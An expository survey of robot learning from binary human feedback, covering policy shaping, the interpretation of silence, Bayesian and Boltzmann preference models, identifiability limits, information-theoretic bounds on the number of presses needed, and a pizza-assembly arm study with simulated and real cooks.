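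Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. When every label was correct, it learned faster than three methods that converted labels into numbers. When only 55% were correct, those three methods did worse at Pac-Man than a program with no teacher, while policy shaping did about as well as that program. Policy shaping had an advantage because the researchers gave it the value of C but left the other methods on settings they had chosen for perfect labels.

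*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) found that programs learned to play Pac-Man better with help from people than from a simulated teacher. In the study, 26 people judged the moves in recorded games. On one board, programs that learned with their help averaged 462 points, against 444 with the simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On a second board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354, in the same order. The simulated teacher's feedback was based on one winning strategy, so it marked many moves from other winning strategies as bad, whereas the people accepted several good strategies.

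The formula assumes that errors are independent, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, so three presses from Ana probably justify less than 98% confidence. The full version of the method also assumes that each situation has only one right action, which is a poor fit for a cook who doesn't mind whether the mushrooms or the olives come first.

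### What silence means

TAMER, COACH and the original version of policy shaping learn nothing when the person gives no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that this wastes information. For example, if a dog trainer gives treats but never scolds, withholding a treat suggests that the dog did the wrong thing.

In their model, the person first decides whether the action was right and gets this wrong with probability ε. The person then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seemed right and μ₋ after one that seemed wrong. The chances of silence are therefore

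P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If a person usually praises and rarely complains (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9, ε = 0.05), silence follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. For a robot that began with even odds, silence then makes it 86% likely that the action was wrong. If the person instead complains often and rarely praises (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), the same silence makes it 86% likely that the action was right.

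Loftin and colleagues sorted real training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. The sessions came from two studies with volunteers and three with paid workers. The studies with paid workers varied whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| How the person gave feedback | What silence suggests | Volunteer sessions | Paid online sessions |
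|---|---|---|---|
| Usually responded to both right and wrong actions | Little either way | 93 | 446 |
| Usually responded only to right actions | The action was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Usually responded only to wrong actions | The action was right | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responded | Little either way | 3 | 10 |

Much of the difference probably arose because the researchers had recruited many of the volunteers through dog-training groups, where teaching by reward alone is common.

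A robot won't know in advance what a trainer means by silence, so Loftin and colleagues wrote a program that infers this during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the program can check how often the trainer stayed silent after that action. They tested it with people who taught a virtual dog to chase rats arriving from 12 positions. The program learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. But misjudging a trainer's habits is worse than ignoring them. In simulations, a learner that took silence as approval when the trainer meant it as criticism failed to learn the task in most runs.

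In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, teachers were silent about 30% of the time, and the program learned faster when it treated silence as approval, even for people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier finding, but part of the benefit came from the recorded games rather than from what the teachers meant. The games contained mostly sensible moves, and treating every move as good also worked better than treating every move as bad.

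Neither result establishes what silence means in a kitchen, because the people in both studies had nothing to do but teach, unlike the Nao players or someone making dinner. If a cook is silent after 95% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, the robot can learn almost nothing from a single silence.

Silence means more when the person is responsible for stepping in. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, had an expert supervise a self-driving car and take over when necessary. The car treated its driving as good enough whenever the expert left it alone, and treated the situation just before a takeover as bad. It learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of the expert's driving. (A takeover also shows the car what to do instead, which a "bad" press doesn't.)

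Supervisors often take over late, however, because they are distracted or hope the robot will recover. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) has the robot look back over a longer period and compare it with periods that did not lead to a takeover, to find the actions that caused the trouble. This reduced crashes in simulated driving, but the supervisor has to tell the robot roughly how late each takeover was.

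### From ratings to comparisons

More recent work on live feedback starts from the premise that people's rating standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who had each rated a learning program on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes per game, in bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They found that the same person had given very different ratings to moments that looked nearly identical within a session. A model trained to predict the raw ratings has to fit these contradictions.

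They solve this by comparing only ratings that a person gave at about the same time. They take ten ratings in a row, covering five seconds, and turn them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, but ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. The program learns a reward function from these comparisons and uses it to keep training after the person has left.

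This method beat a model of the raw ratings in all three games when it used the 15 raters who had done best on cognitive tests. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than that model in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had all 50 raters' models vote on which behaviour was better. The voting version did best overall, and it beat expert-designed rewards in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

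Voting works here because everyone agrees that finding the treasure is good. It would be a mistake for preferences, because it averages away the differences between people that the robot needs to learn. A vote between Ana and Ben would produce a kitchen robot that suits at most one of them. The version for one person is more relevant, but good and bad buttons would give it less information than a continuous scale does. If the person pressed only "bad" for five seconds, the result would be 45 ties, even though the person's feedback was clear.

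Other work labels longer pieces of behaviour. In the 2026 study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, each good or bad label covers a stretch of movement, and a success or failure label can cover a whole attempt. Reaction time hardly matters, because the person can wait until the end. But if someone labels a delivery made up of 200 small movements "bad", the robot can't tell from that label which movement was at fault. It needs enough labelled deliveries to find out what the bad ones have in common.

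### Moving to a new kitchen

A person's approval of an action applies to the situation in which they gave it. The basic version of Loftin and colleagues' program keeps a separate record for each situation, so it can't apply what it learns about a rat on the left to a rat on the right. Policy shaping also counts feedback separately for each situation. Knox and colleagues describe a related drawback of TAMER. The trainer has to indicate what is right in every context, such as turning left at a certain corner, and can't simply approve of reaching the goal.

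A good description of the situation helps the robot learn. Nexi's only inputs were its distance and angle to the object, so it could stay two feet from the object wherever the trainer put it. But this worked because someone had already chosen the two measurements that mattered.

Loftin and colleagues also tried a version that infers the trainer's goal. They tested it with a simulated trainer on a grid of 225 squares and gave the program 192 possible goals, each a combination of a place to reach and obstacles to avoid. When the trainer responded to nearly everything, the program identified the right goal after about 39 presses, far fewer than one per square. Each press was evidence about the goal, and the goal determined what to do even on squares the program had never visited.

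The pizza arm faces the same problem if Ana moves house. Suppose the sauce was on the left in her old kitchen, and she pressed "bad" whenever the arm reached left before the cheese was out. If the sauce is on the right in her new kitchen, an arm that has learned only to avoid reaching left will start with the sauce. Ana will have to teach the arm again, even though she still wants the cheese first.

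## Inferring the preference behind a reaction

If the robot infers that Ana likes the cheese first, it can bring the cheese first in any kitchen, wherever the containers are. To infer this, it has to treat each press as evidence about a preference it can't observe. Bayes' rule gives how much each press should change the robot's probabilities.

Suppose a cook wants one of four items, A, B, C or D, and the robot begins by giving each a probability of 0.25. The cook presses the wrong button one time in ten. The robot hands over item A, and the cook presses "good".

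The robot multiplies the probability of each wish by the probability that a cook with that wish would press "good". That second probability is 0.9 if the cook wants A. It is 0.1 if the cook wants something else, because the cook would then press "good" only by mistake. The results are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for A and 0.025 for each of the others, or 0.3 in total. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, so the probability of A is now 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

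| Wish | At the start | After "good" | After a second "good" for A | If the first press was "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| B, C and D (each) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

A single "good" raises A's probability to 0.75, but a single "bad" leaves three items tied at 0.32. The cook would have to reject A, B and C in turn before D reached 0.75.

The gap widens with the number of possible wishes, and a "bad" gives little information about what the person wants when there are many. With 20 possible wishes, a "good" would raise the probability of item A from 0.05 to 0.32, while a "bad" would raise the probability of each other item only from 0.05 to 0.052.

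When a polite cook presses "bad", the robot can be fairly sure it made the wrong choice and still have almost no idea what the right one was. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which Ana was polite and the robot learned more from her complaints than from her praise, because there it was learning whether she liked the delivery rather than what she wants.

### From wishes to weights

Preference weights can take any values, so the robot can't list them as it listed the four items. It needs a formula for the probability of a press under any weights. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, describe a system that learns from several kinds of feedback by translating each piece of feedback into two sets of behaviours. The set c+ holds the behaviours that the person accepted, and c− holds the ones that the person rejected. The probability of the feedback is then

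P(feedback | w) = sum over c+ of exp(β · r) / sum over c+ and c− of exp(β · r)

where r = w · φ is the score of a behaviour under the weights w. This is the Boltzmann model again, and it gives the probability that an imperfect chooser would pick something from the accepted set.

| Press | Accepted (c+) | Rejected (c−) |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | What the robot did | Everything else it could have done |
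| "Bad" | Everything else it could have done | What the robot did |

A robot usually has infinitely many possible trajectories, so Fitzgerald and colleagues use a random sample of them. Candon and colleagues apply the same sets to the pizza arm but judge single actions, so "everything else" means the other actions available to the arm at that moment. They also include the known goal reward in the score. If the arm brings the only container that the pizza still needs, the recipe already explains a "good" press, so the press hardly changes the preference weights.

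To illustrate the formula, suppose the arm must infer whether Ana or Ben is cooking. It can make either of the two deliveries from the earlier example or a third that neither cook likes much. The features are again cheese before sauce and a clear worktop.

| Delivery | Features | Ana's score, weights (1, 2) | Ben's score, weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese first, crowded worktop | (1, 0.2) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
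| Sauce first, clear worktop | (0, 0.9) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Sauce first, crowded worktop | (0, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The arm makes the clear delivery. With β = 1, the probability that Ana responds "good" is exp(1.8) / (exp(1.4) + exp(1.8) + exp(0.4)), or 52%. The probability that Ben does is 19%. If the arm initially considers Ana and Ben equally likely to be cooking, a "good" makes it 73% likely that Ana is cooking, and a "bad" makes it 63% likely that Ben is.

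In practice the robot doesn't have two known people to choose between. Both systems instead keep a collection of candidate weights, which they set at random to begin with. After each piece of feedback they adjust every candidate by gradient ascent, which means taking small steps in whichever direction makes all the feedback so far more probable. For one press, the direction is

β · (average features of c+ − average features of c+ and c− together)

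where behaviours that score higher under the candidate's current weights count for more in the averages.

A candidate with weights (0, 0) gives all three deliveries the same score, so their average features are (0.33, 0.43). A "good" for the clear delivery pushes the weights by (0, 0.9) − (0.33, 0.43) = (−0.33, +0.47), towards caring less about cheese and more about clutter. A "bad" pushes them by (+0.17, −0.23), half as far in the opposite direction. With eleven possible deliveries it would push them only a tenth as far, because the push is spread over ten alternatives. As with the four items, a "bad" therefore gives less information about the preference than a "good".

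The average of the candidates is the robot's estimate. Their spread gives some idea of how uncertain the estimate is, but it can understate the uncertainty. In the four-item example, the robot kept a probability for every wish, even the unlikely ones, whereas gradient ascent moves all the candidates towards the weights that fit best. If only one set of weights fits best, the candidates can bunch together around it after very little evidence.

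The assumed β also matters because it multiplies every step, and setting it too low for a reliable person can make the robot's estimate less accurate. Candon and colleagues ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each with a simulated cook whose presses were always correct. When the robot learned from presses alone and assumed β = 0.1, which treats them as nearly random, its final estimate was 0.44 away from the true weights. With β set to 1 or 10, the error averaged about 0.15.

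### Three meanings of "good"

The sets above are based on the assumption that when people say "good", they mean the robot did the best thing it could have done. Other researchers use weaker meanings.

| What "good" means | Probability of "good" for a behaviour with score r |
|---|---|
| The best available | exp(β · r) / sum of exp(β · r) over everything the robot could have done |
| Good enough | 1 if r reaches the person's threshold, otherwise 0 |
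| Probably good | 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) |

Under the "best available" meaning, the probability of a "good" depends heavily on how many options there are. If the arm could make 50 equally perfect deliveries, the formula gives each a 2% chance of a "good", although a real cook would be happy with any of them. Candon and colleagues' simulated cook presses "good" whenever no other action would have scored higher, so it always approves either of two actions that tie for best, while the robot's formula gives each at most a 50% chance of a "good".

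If "good" means "good enough", the other options don't matter. A cook might be satisfied with any delivery that scores at least 1.2. Fitzgerald and colleagues' simulated teacher uses this meaning, but their robot interprets each "good" as "best available". Their tests therefore include a mild version of the misunderstanding that a real robot would face.

Under the "probably good" rule, a higher score makes a "good" more likely but never guarantees one. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, use it for a single verdict on a whole trajectory. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a "good", a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. They choose the weights that make the observed verdicts most probable, with a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, weights that explain every verdict so far would grow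 forever, because doubling them makes those verdicts even more probable.

A noisy threshold connects the last two meanings. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, studied people walking in a powered exoskeleton who gave each gait a label from an ordered scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". With only two labels, their formula becomes

P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − b) / c))

where b is the person's threshold and c is how noisy their verdicts are. As c shrinks towards zero this becomes "good enough", and with b = 0 and c = 1 it is "probably good". Li and colleagues chose b and c in advance, because estimating them during learning can take a lot of computation. That saves time, but it means the robot relies on a guess about how demanding the person is.

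Leaving out the threshold can make someone's verdicts impossible to explain. Suppose a cook presses "bad" for a delivery with cheese first and a crowded worktop, features (1, 0), and "bad" for one with sauce first and a clear worktop, (0, 1), but "good" for one with cheese first and a clear worktop, (1, 1). If a likely "bad" requires a score below zero, both weights must be negative. Their sum is also negative, so the formula makes the third delivery a likely "bad". With a threshold of 1.5, weights of (1, 1) explain all three verdicts.

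The threshold doesn't have to be a separate number if the scoring rule can shift all its scores to account for it. Kim and colleagues use the plain "probably good" formula, although their simulated users press "good" only when a score between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5. Their robot learns rewards with a neural network, which can lower all its scores so that zero falls at the users' cut-off. A weighted sum can do this only if it includes a feature that always equals 1.

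### What happens when the robot picks the wrong meaning

Suppose Ana is easy-going and presses "good" for any delivery that scores at least 1.2. The arm brings the cheese first and crowds the worktop. She would have preferred the clear delivery, but this one scores 1.4, so she presses "good".

If Ben has the same standard, he would also have pressed "good", since his score is 2.2. The press therefore gives no information about which of them is cooking, and a robot that interpreted "good" correctly would stay at even odds. A robot that interprets it as "best available" instead calculates, at β = 1, that Ana would press "good" with probability 35% and Ben with probability 71%, so it concludes that the cook is 67% likely to be Ben.

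More feedback makes this worse. If the arm makes the same delivery five times and Ana approves each time, the robot's estimated probability that it is working for Ben rises to 97%. It then keeps bringing the cheese first on a crowded worktop, and her approval keeps reinforcing the mistake. A robot that modeled her standard correctly would have a reason to try the clear delivery, because Ana would press "good" for it and Ben, who scores it 0.9, would press "bad".

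Even with the right weights, the robot still needs an objective. Chatterji and colleagues' learner tries to get as many "good" verdicts as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) instead infers the rewards from the verdicts and maximises those.

These aims can conflict. Suppose one delivery always scores 2, while another is equally likely to score 5 or 0. The second has a higher average score, 2.5, but gets a "good" only 75% of the time, compared with 88% for the first. A robot that maximises the number of "good" presses will choose the first, because a "good" for something excellent counts no more than a "good" for something decent. If the scores measure what the cook wants, the robot should maximise the average score instead.

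### Good compared with what?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's idea of reward-rational choice, which treats every reaction as a choice between robot behaviours, helps show how these models differ. When a person presses "good" or "bad", it is obvious which behaviour "good" chooses, so the models differ mainly in how they interpret "bad".

For Jeon and colleagues it is the behaviour the person had expected, so their formula can be rewritten as

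P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(what the robot did) − r(what the person expected))))

This is the noisy threshold formula, with the expected score as the threshold b and 1/β as the noise c. A person's threshold then rises when they come to expect more, so it isn't a fixed trait. That fits the experiment in which people punished a virtual dog for a detour after it had shown them a better route.

The two approaches also treat large sets of alternatives differently. When a reaction stands for many behaviours, Jeon and colleagues average their rewards, whereas INQUIRE adds up the exponentials of those rewards. In the earlier example of 50 equally perfect deliveries, if "bad" stands for an even mix of the 49 that the robot didn't make, averaging gives "good" a probability of 50% and adding gives it 2%. Neither is close to the 100% one would expect from a contented cook, so "good enough" describes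 that person better.

In the extreme case of a person who never makes mistakes, each press is either consistent with a given set of weights or rules it out. If the robot knows what the person expected, each press cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the robot discards everything on one side. If "good" means "best available", a "good" leaves only the weights for which the robot's behaviour beats or equals every alternative, which may be a small region, and a "bad" removes only that region.

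An off switch is easier to interpret than a "bad" button because the robot knows both options and can compare them directly. Jeon and colleagues treat switching the robot off as choosing a trajectory in which it stops and stays where it is over the one it was about to follow. When Ana presses "bad", the robot doesn't know what she was comparing the delivery with.

### What no amount of feedback can reveal

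Even unlimited button presses can't reveal everything about a person's preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They analyse comparisons and demonstrations rather than good/bad presses, but much of their reasoning carries over.

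First, the scale of the weights can stay hidden. If Ana presses "good" whenever a delivery scores above zero, weights of (1, 2) and (10, 20) produce the same presses. Engineers face the same problem when they reconstruct a signal from yes/no measurements. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) notes that the sign of a weighted sum doesn't reveal the overall size of the weights, but shows that adding suitable known shifts to the sums makes the size recoverable.

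A known threshold also lets the robot distinguish between weights that differ only in scale. If Ana's threshold is 1, the delivery with sauce first and a crowded worktop scores 0.4 under weights of (1, 2) and gets a "bad", but scores 4 under weights of (10, 20) and gets a "good".

A person's mistakes can also reveal the scale. If Ana repeatedly compares the clear delivery with the crowded one and picks the clear one 60% of the time, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that their scores differ by about 0.4. If she never made a mistake, she would pick the clear one every time, whether the difference was 0.4 or 40. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones, but caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The robot must also know β to infer the scale.

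Noise helps less when scores are extreme. With the "probably good" formula, a score of 5 gets a "good" 99.3% of the time and a score of 6 gets one 99.8% of the time, so the robot will have trouble telling the two apart. Chatterji and colleagues prove a guarantee for their algorithm, but it includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* proves that an exponential factor is unavoidable with binary feedback.

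The scale of the weights often doesn't matter. Doubling every weight doesn't change which delivery is best, so Jeon and colleagues fix the length of the weights at 1 in one of their experiments. The scale matters when the robot has to weigh Ana's preferences against something else, such as getting dinner ready ten minutes sooner. The robot then needs to estimate how much she minds the clutter, as well as whether she minds it more than the order of the ingredients.

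The person's threshold can also be impossible to determine. Weights of (1, 2) with a threshold of 1 produce the same verdicts as weights of (10, 20) with a threshold of 10. Adding 5 to every score and to the threshold also leaves the verdicts unchanged. If the robot sees both "good" and "bad" presses for varied deliveries, it can at least work out where the threshold lies relative to the weights. But if it sees only "good" presses, it can't tell whether the cook likes its deliveries a lot or has low standards.

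The robot also can't learn the weight of a feature that has the same value in every behaviour. In the gradient formula, such a feature has the same average in both sets, so the difference is zero and the weight doesn't change. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a grid with a rug in it. When a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, the robot learns about the person's preference regarding the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so it learns nothing about how much the person cares about reaching it.

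Features that vary only together cause a similar problem. Suppose the arm can make only two deliveries, cheese first with a crowded worktop, (1, 0.2), and sauce first with a clear one, (0, 0.9). Under the "best available" meaning, Ana's presses depend only on the difference between the two deliveries' scores, w₁ − 0.7w₂, which is −0.4 for her. A cook with weights of (8, 12) has the same difference, so would press each button with the same probability as Ana. To tell the two apart, the robot needs a delivery that changes the order but changes the clutter by a different amount.

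Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as all the remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour, which may no longer be true in a new environment. They prove that many kinds of data from one environment can leave the reward function almost completely unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the next. Their result is for reward functions that can give any score to any combination of state, action and next state. The reward function of a robot with eight fixed features is far more constrained, because evidence about a feature in one situation applies in all of them.

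But the arm needs evidence about the feature. Suppose the worktop in Ana's old kitchen had room for only one container. The arm could learn from her presses there that she likes the cheese first, but it could learn nothing about her preference on clutter. If the worktop in her new kitchen has room for six containers, the arm will have to decide how many to put out at once, and its candidate weights for clutter will still be the random numbers it started with.

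## How many reactions are needed

With two buttons, a cook can give the arm at most one bit of information per press, which is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If there are eight equally likely preferences, a well-chosen press rules out four of them, a second rules out two more and a third leaves one. Any algorithm therefore needs at least log₂ N presses to single out one of N equally likely preferences, even if the cook never makes a mistake. For 1,000 preferences that is ten presses, because ten halvings can narrow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 preferences to one.

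Once the arm has learned something, the preferences are no longer equally likely. A more general measure of its uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy H is 2 bits when four wishes are equally likely and 0 when the arm is certain of one. The information gain of a press is the average drop in H over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The average is needed because a single press can raise H, for example when a cook rejects something the arm was nearly sure they wanted.

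A cook wants one of four equally likely items and presses the wrong button one time in ten. If the robot arm hands over item A, a "good" would cut the uncertainty about which item the cook wants from 2 bits to 1.21, and a "bad" would cut it only to 1.75. The probability of "good" is 0.3, so the average uncertainty after the reaction is 0.3 × 1.21 + 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.59 bits, and the information gain is 0.41 bits.

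The gain is well below one bit partly because the cook makes mistakes and partly because the arm was already expecting a "bad". If it could put out A and B together, and the cook pressed "good" when either was the right item, both answers would be equally likely and the gain would rise to 0.53 bits. That is the most any press can provide if one in ten is wrong. For an error rate e, the maximum is

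1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Share of presses that are wrong | Most bits per press | Fewest presses to single out one of 1,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | About 340 |

These are minimums, since they assume that every press splits the remaining probability evenly. A robot will usually need a few more presses to reach a confident estimate.

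In practice, people mostly press "good". In the Nao study, 84% of presses were positive, so each press carried at most 0.63 bits, even if no press was wrong. If the arm improves until the cook approves 95% of the time, that maximum falls to 0.29 bits. The arm will therefore be slow to learn about the few things it still gets wrong.

### More features and finer weights

To apply this to preference weights, suppose each weight can take one of ten values. The eight weights in the pizza study then have 100 million possible combinations. Log₂ of 100 million is about 26.6, so 27 error-free presses could in principle be enough to identify the right one, or about 50 if one in ten is wrong.

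Adding a ninth feature multiplies the number of possibilities by ten but adds only 3.3 bits, or about six presses at the same error rate. Making all eight weights twice as precise adds one bit per weight, or about 15 presses in total. In the best case, then, the number of presses needed grows linearly with the number of features and logarithmically with the precision.

How near a robot can get to this depends on whether it can find behaviours that split the remaining possibilities evenly. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts with a case where this is easy. Suppose Ana presses "bad" whenever the robot stops closer to her than some distance, and "good" otherwise. The robot has to find that distance to the nearest centimetre, somewhere between 0 and 2 metres. It can try 1 metre first, then 50 or 150 centimetres depending on her answer, and so on. This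 binary search takes eight presses. A robot that tried distances at random would need about 200.

(One wrong press would send this search into the wrong half for good. A robot working with a real person should lower the probability of the rejected half and not throw it away.)

A similar approach can work with many features. Dasgupta cites earlier results for a learner whose possible behaviours are spread evenly in all directions. The teacher never errs and approves of any behaviour that scores above zero. If the learner chooses which behaviours to have labelled, the number of labels it needs to predict all but a fraction ε of the teacher's verdicts grows like d log(d/ε), where d is the number of features. If the behaviours are chosen at random, the number grows like d/ε. For eight features and 1% errors, these formulas give roughly 77 and 800 labels, leaving out constant factors.

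### When choosing the question doesn't help

Dasgupta's main point is that these savings aren't guaranteed. Suppose the arm has 100 speed settings and the cook likes exactly one of them. Every "bad" rules out a single speed, and the untried speeds all look equally promising, so the arm will need about 50 tries on average and up to 99 if it is unlucky. Log₂ of 100 is only 6.6, but no behaviour available to the arm splits the possibilities in half. (If the cook could press "slower" and "faster" instead, seven presses would be enough.)

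Dasgupta proves a general version of this. Suppose one possible cook approves of nothing, and each of many others approves of a different slice of behaviours, a small fraction ε of the total. A verdict of "bad" on any behaviour rules out at most one of these others, so for some cooks the learner needs about 1/ε labels, however it chooses its questions. The same problem arises when the arm hands over one item at a time. With 20 possible wishes and no mistakes, it may need 19 presses, although the theoretical minimum is five.

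The problem can arise with as few as two features if the person's threshold is unknown. With a threshold of zero and behaviours spread evenly around it, every possible cook approves of half the behaviours. With an unknown threshold, a cook might approve of nearly everything or nearly nothing, and then most presses only confirm the arm's predictions. Including the threshold can therefore make learning from someone's verdicts much slower, although leaving it out can make those verdicts impossible to explain, as we saw.

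The number of reactions needed depends on how picky the person is. If the cook accepts a continuous range of 20 speeds out of 100, the arm will hit one after about five random tries. It can then find each end of the range by binary search, with at most seven presses per end. Dasgupta shows that the total grows roughly like 1/i + log(1/ε), where i is the share of behaviours that get the rarer verdict. The first term comes from finding one example of each verdict, and it is much larger than the second for a very picky or very easy-going person.

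Unusual behaviours can sometimes help. In another of Dasgupta's examples, nearly all the ordinary behaviours get the same verdict, but a rare second kind of behaviour splits the possible preferences in half. If the learner asks about the rare kind first, it works out roughly where the boundary lies and again needs only a logarithmic number of labels. However, it may have to search an enormous number of possible behaviours to find the useful ones.

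These are worst-case results, and they assume the learner has no information about which preferences are common. An arm programmed to expect that most cooks like medium speeds would start there and usually need far fewer than 50 tries. On the other hand, Dasgupta measures success by how well the learner predicts verdicts, which is easier than pleasing someone. An arm that predicted "bad" for all 100 speeds would be correct on 99 of them without finding the one the cook likes.

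### Eight weights and 21 cooks

In the pizza study, the robot has to infer eight weights from button presses it can't plan for. Candon and colleagues call their method PIE, for Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback. It uses the cook's actions as well as the button presses. If the cook adds cheese when they could have added sauce, PIE treats adding cheese as accepted and every other action available at that moment as rejected. It then adjusts the same eight weights as it does after a press.

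In the first test, the 100 simulated cooks described earlier had randomly drawn weights and judged every action the arm took over ten pizzas. The arm chose its actions from the recipe alone, with some randomness, so it didn't use what it had learned or try out deliveries to learn more.

The researchers measured success by weight error and conflict percentage. The weight error is the straight-line distance between the robot's estimated weights and the true weights. If one weight is off by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest are right, the error is 0.5. The conflict percentage is the share of actions that differed from the best action under the true weights when a simulated robot made a whole pizza using its current estimate. A lower weight error doesn't always mean a lower conflict percentage, because a small error sometimes changes which action is best, while a sizeable one may not.

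| | Buttons only | Cook's actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cooks: final weight error | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Real cooks: final weight error | 1.005 | 0.911 | 0.849 |
| Real cooks: conflict percentage | 46.6% | 33.3% | 36.4% |

In simulation, combining button presses with the cook's actions was clearly better than using either alone (p < 0.0001 for the effect of feedback type). But the simulated figures are averages over three values of β, and one of them, 0.1, understates how useful the buttons were because it gives correct presses too little weight. With β at 1 or 10, adding the cook's actions still nearly halved the error, from about 0.15 to 0.08 or 0.09.

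A second simulation tested the effect of the robot misjudging how carefully the cook acts. The cook's actions followed a β of 1 (less careful) or 10 (more careful), and the robot assumed one of these two values. The final error was higher when the robot assumed the wrong value, especially when it assumed 10 and the cook's β was 1. The β it assumed for the presses mattered less, with an error of 0.10 for a β of 10 and 0.12 for a β of 1. The error was highest when the robot was wrong about both the actions and the presses.

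Candon and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them students, for sessions of about 45 minutes. Each person made a practice pizza, chose a preference from a list and talked through hypothetical situations to check that they understood it. They then made three pizzas with the arm, while a small tabletop robot called Shutter occasionally reminded them to give feedback. The researchers used the practice pizza to fit each person's β for presses and for actions, and ran the learning afterwards on the recorded data.

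The errors were several times larger than in simulation. With buttons alone, nearly half of the robot's actions would have gone against the person's preference. The differences between the three kinds of feedback were also less clear. The overall test gave p = 0.07, meaning that if the three were equally good, differences this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The error with buttons alone was 0.083 higher than the average of the three (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.161), but the researchers did not compare the three directly with one another, and they advise caution.

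The paper describes the trend in the real results as similar to the simulation's. This holds for the weight error, which was lowest when both signals were used, but not for the conflict percentage, where the cook's actions alone did slightly better than both together. That gap is only three percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of about six, so it may well be chance. The study still gives reason to think that buttons alone were the weakest signal, but little reason to think that adding them to the cook's actions helped.

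### Why real cooks taught the robot less

Part of the gap between simulated and real cooks is due to how much feedback they gave. A pizza with five ingredients takes the arm at least ten actions, five to pick up the containers and five to put them down. The simulated robot therefore received about 100 verdicts over ten pizzas, several times the theoretical minimum of 27 for eight weights with ten possible values each. Real people made three pizzas and gave feedback only when they chose to. Someone who judged a third of the arm's actions would have given about ten verdicts, or at most ten bits of information, which is too little for any algorithm to determine eight unrelated weights to that precision.

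The cook's actions don't run out in the same way, because a cook has to do something with every ingredient. Whenever there are several options, the choice may provide information without any extra effort from the cook. This probably explains much of why actions did better than buttons with real people after doing about equally well in simulation, where there was button feedback for every step.

The simulated cooks were also unrealistically easy to understand. They never pressed the wrong button, whereas a real person may press "bad" because the arm was slow or because of something it did two actions ago. Candon and colleagues made the simulated presses perfect because earlier work had found binary feedback less noisy than other kinds of explicit feedback, but it can still contain errors. The simulated cooks also chose their actions using the same formula the robot used to interpret them.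 Real cooks may plan several steps ahead, follow a habit or forget the preference they picked from the list. A single practice pizza also provides very little data for estimating how reliable someone is.

The robot's task would have been easier if it had been given the list from which participants picked their preferences. It started from random weights and had to estimate eight free numbers. With the list, it would only have had to work out which entry the person had picked. For a list of 20, five presses could have been enough if all were correct, or nine if one in ten was wrong. But a robot in someone's home won't have a list that is sure to include what the person wants.

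### What other robots needed

Other studies have counted signals in different settings, and many used ratings on a longer scale, which can carry more information. A choice between "bad", "neutral" and "good" carries up to 1.6 bits, and a rating from 0 to 5 carries up to 2.6.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had people rate the behaviour of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. Their method, R4, repeatedly picks one behaviour from each rating class and adjusts the reward function to score them in the right order. With only two classes, this means comparing a "good" behaviour with a "bad" one, so the method would learn which behaviours are better but not where the person's threshold between good and bad lies.

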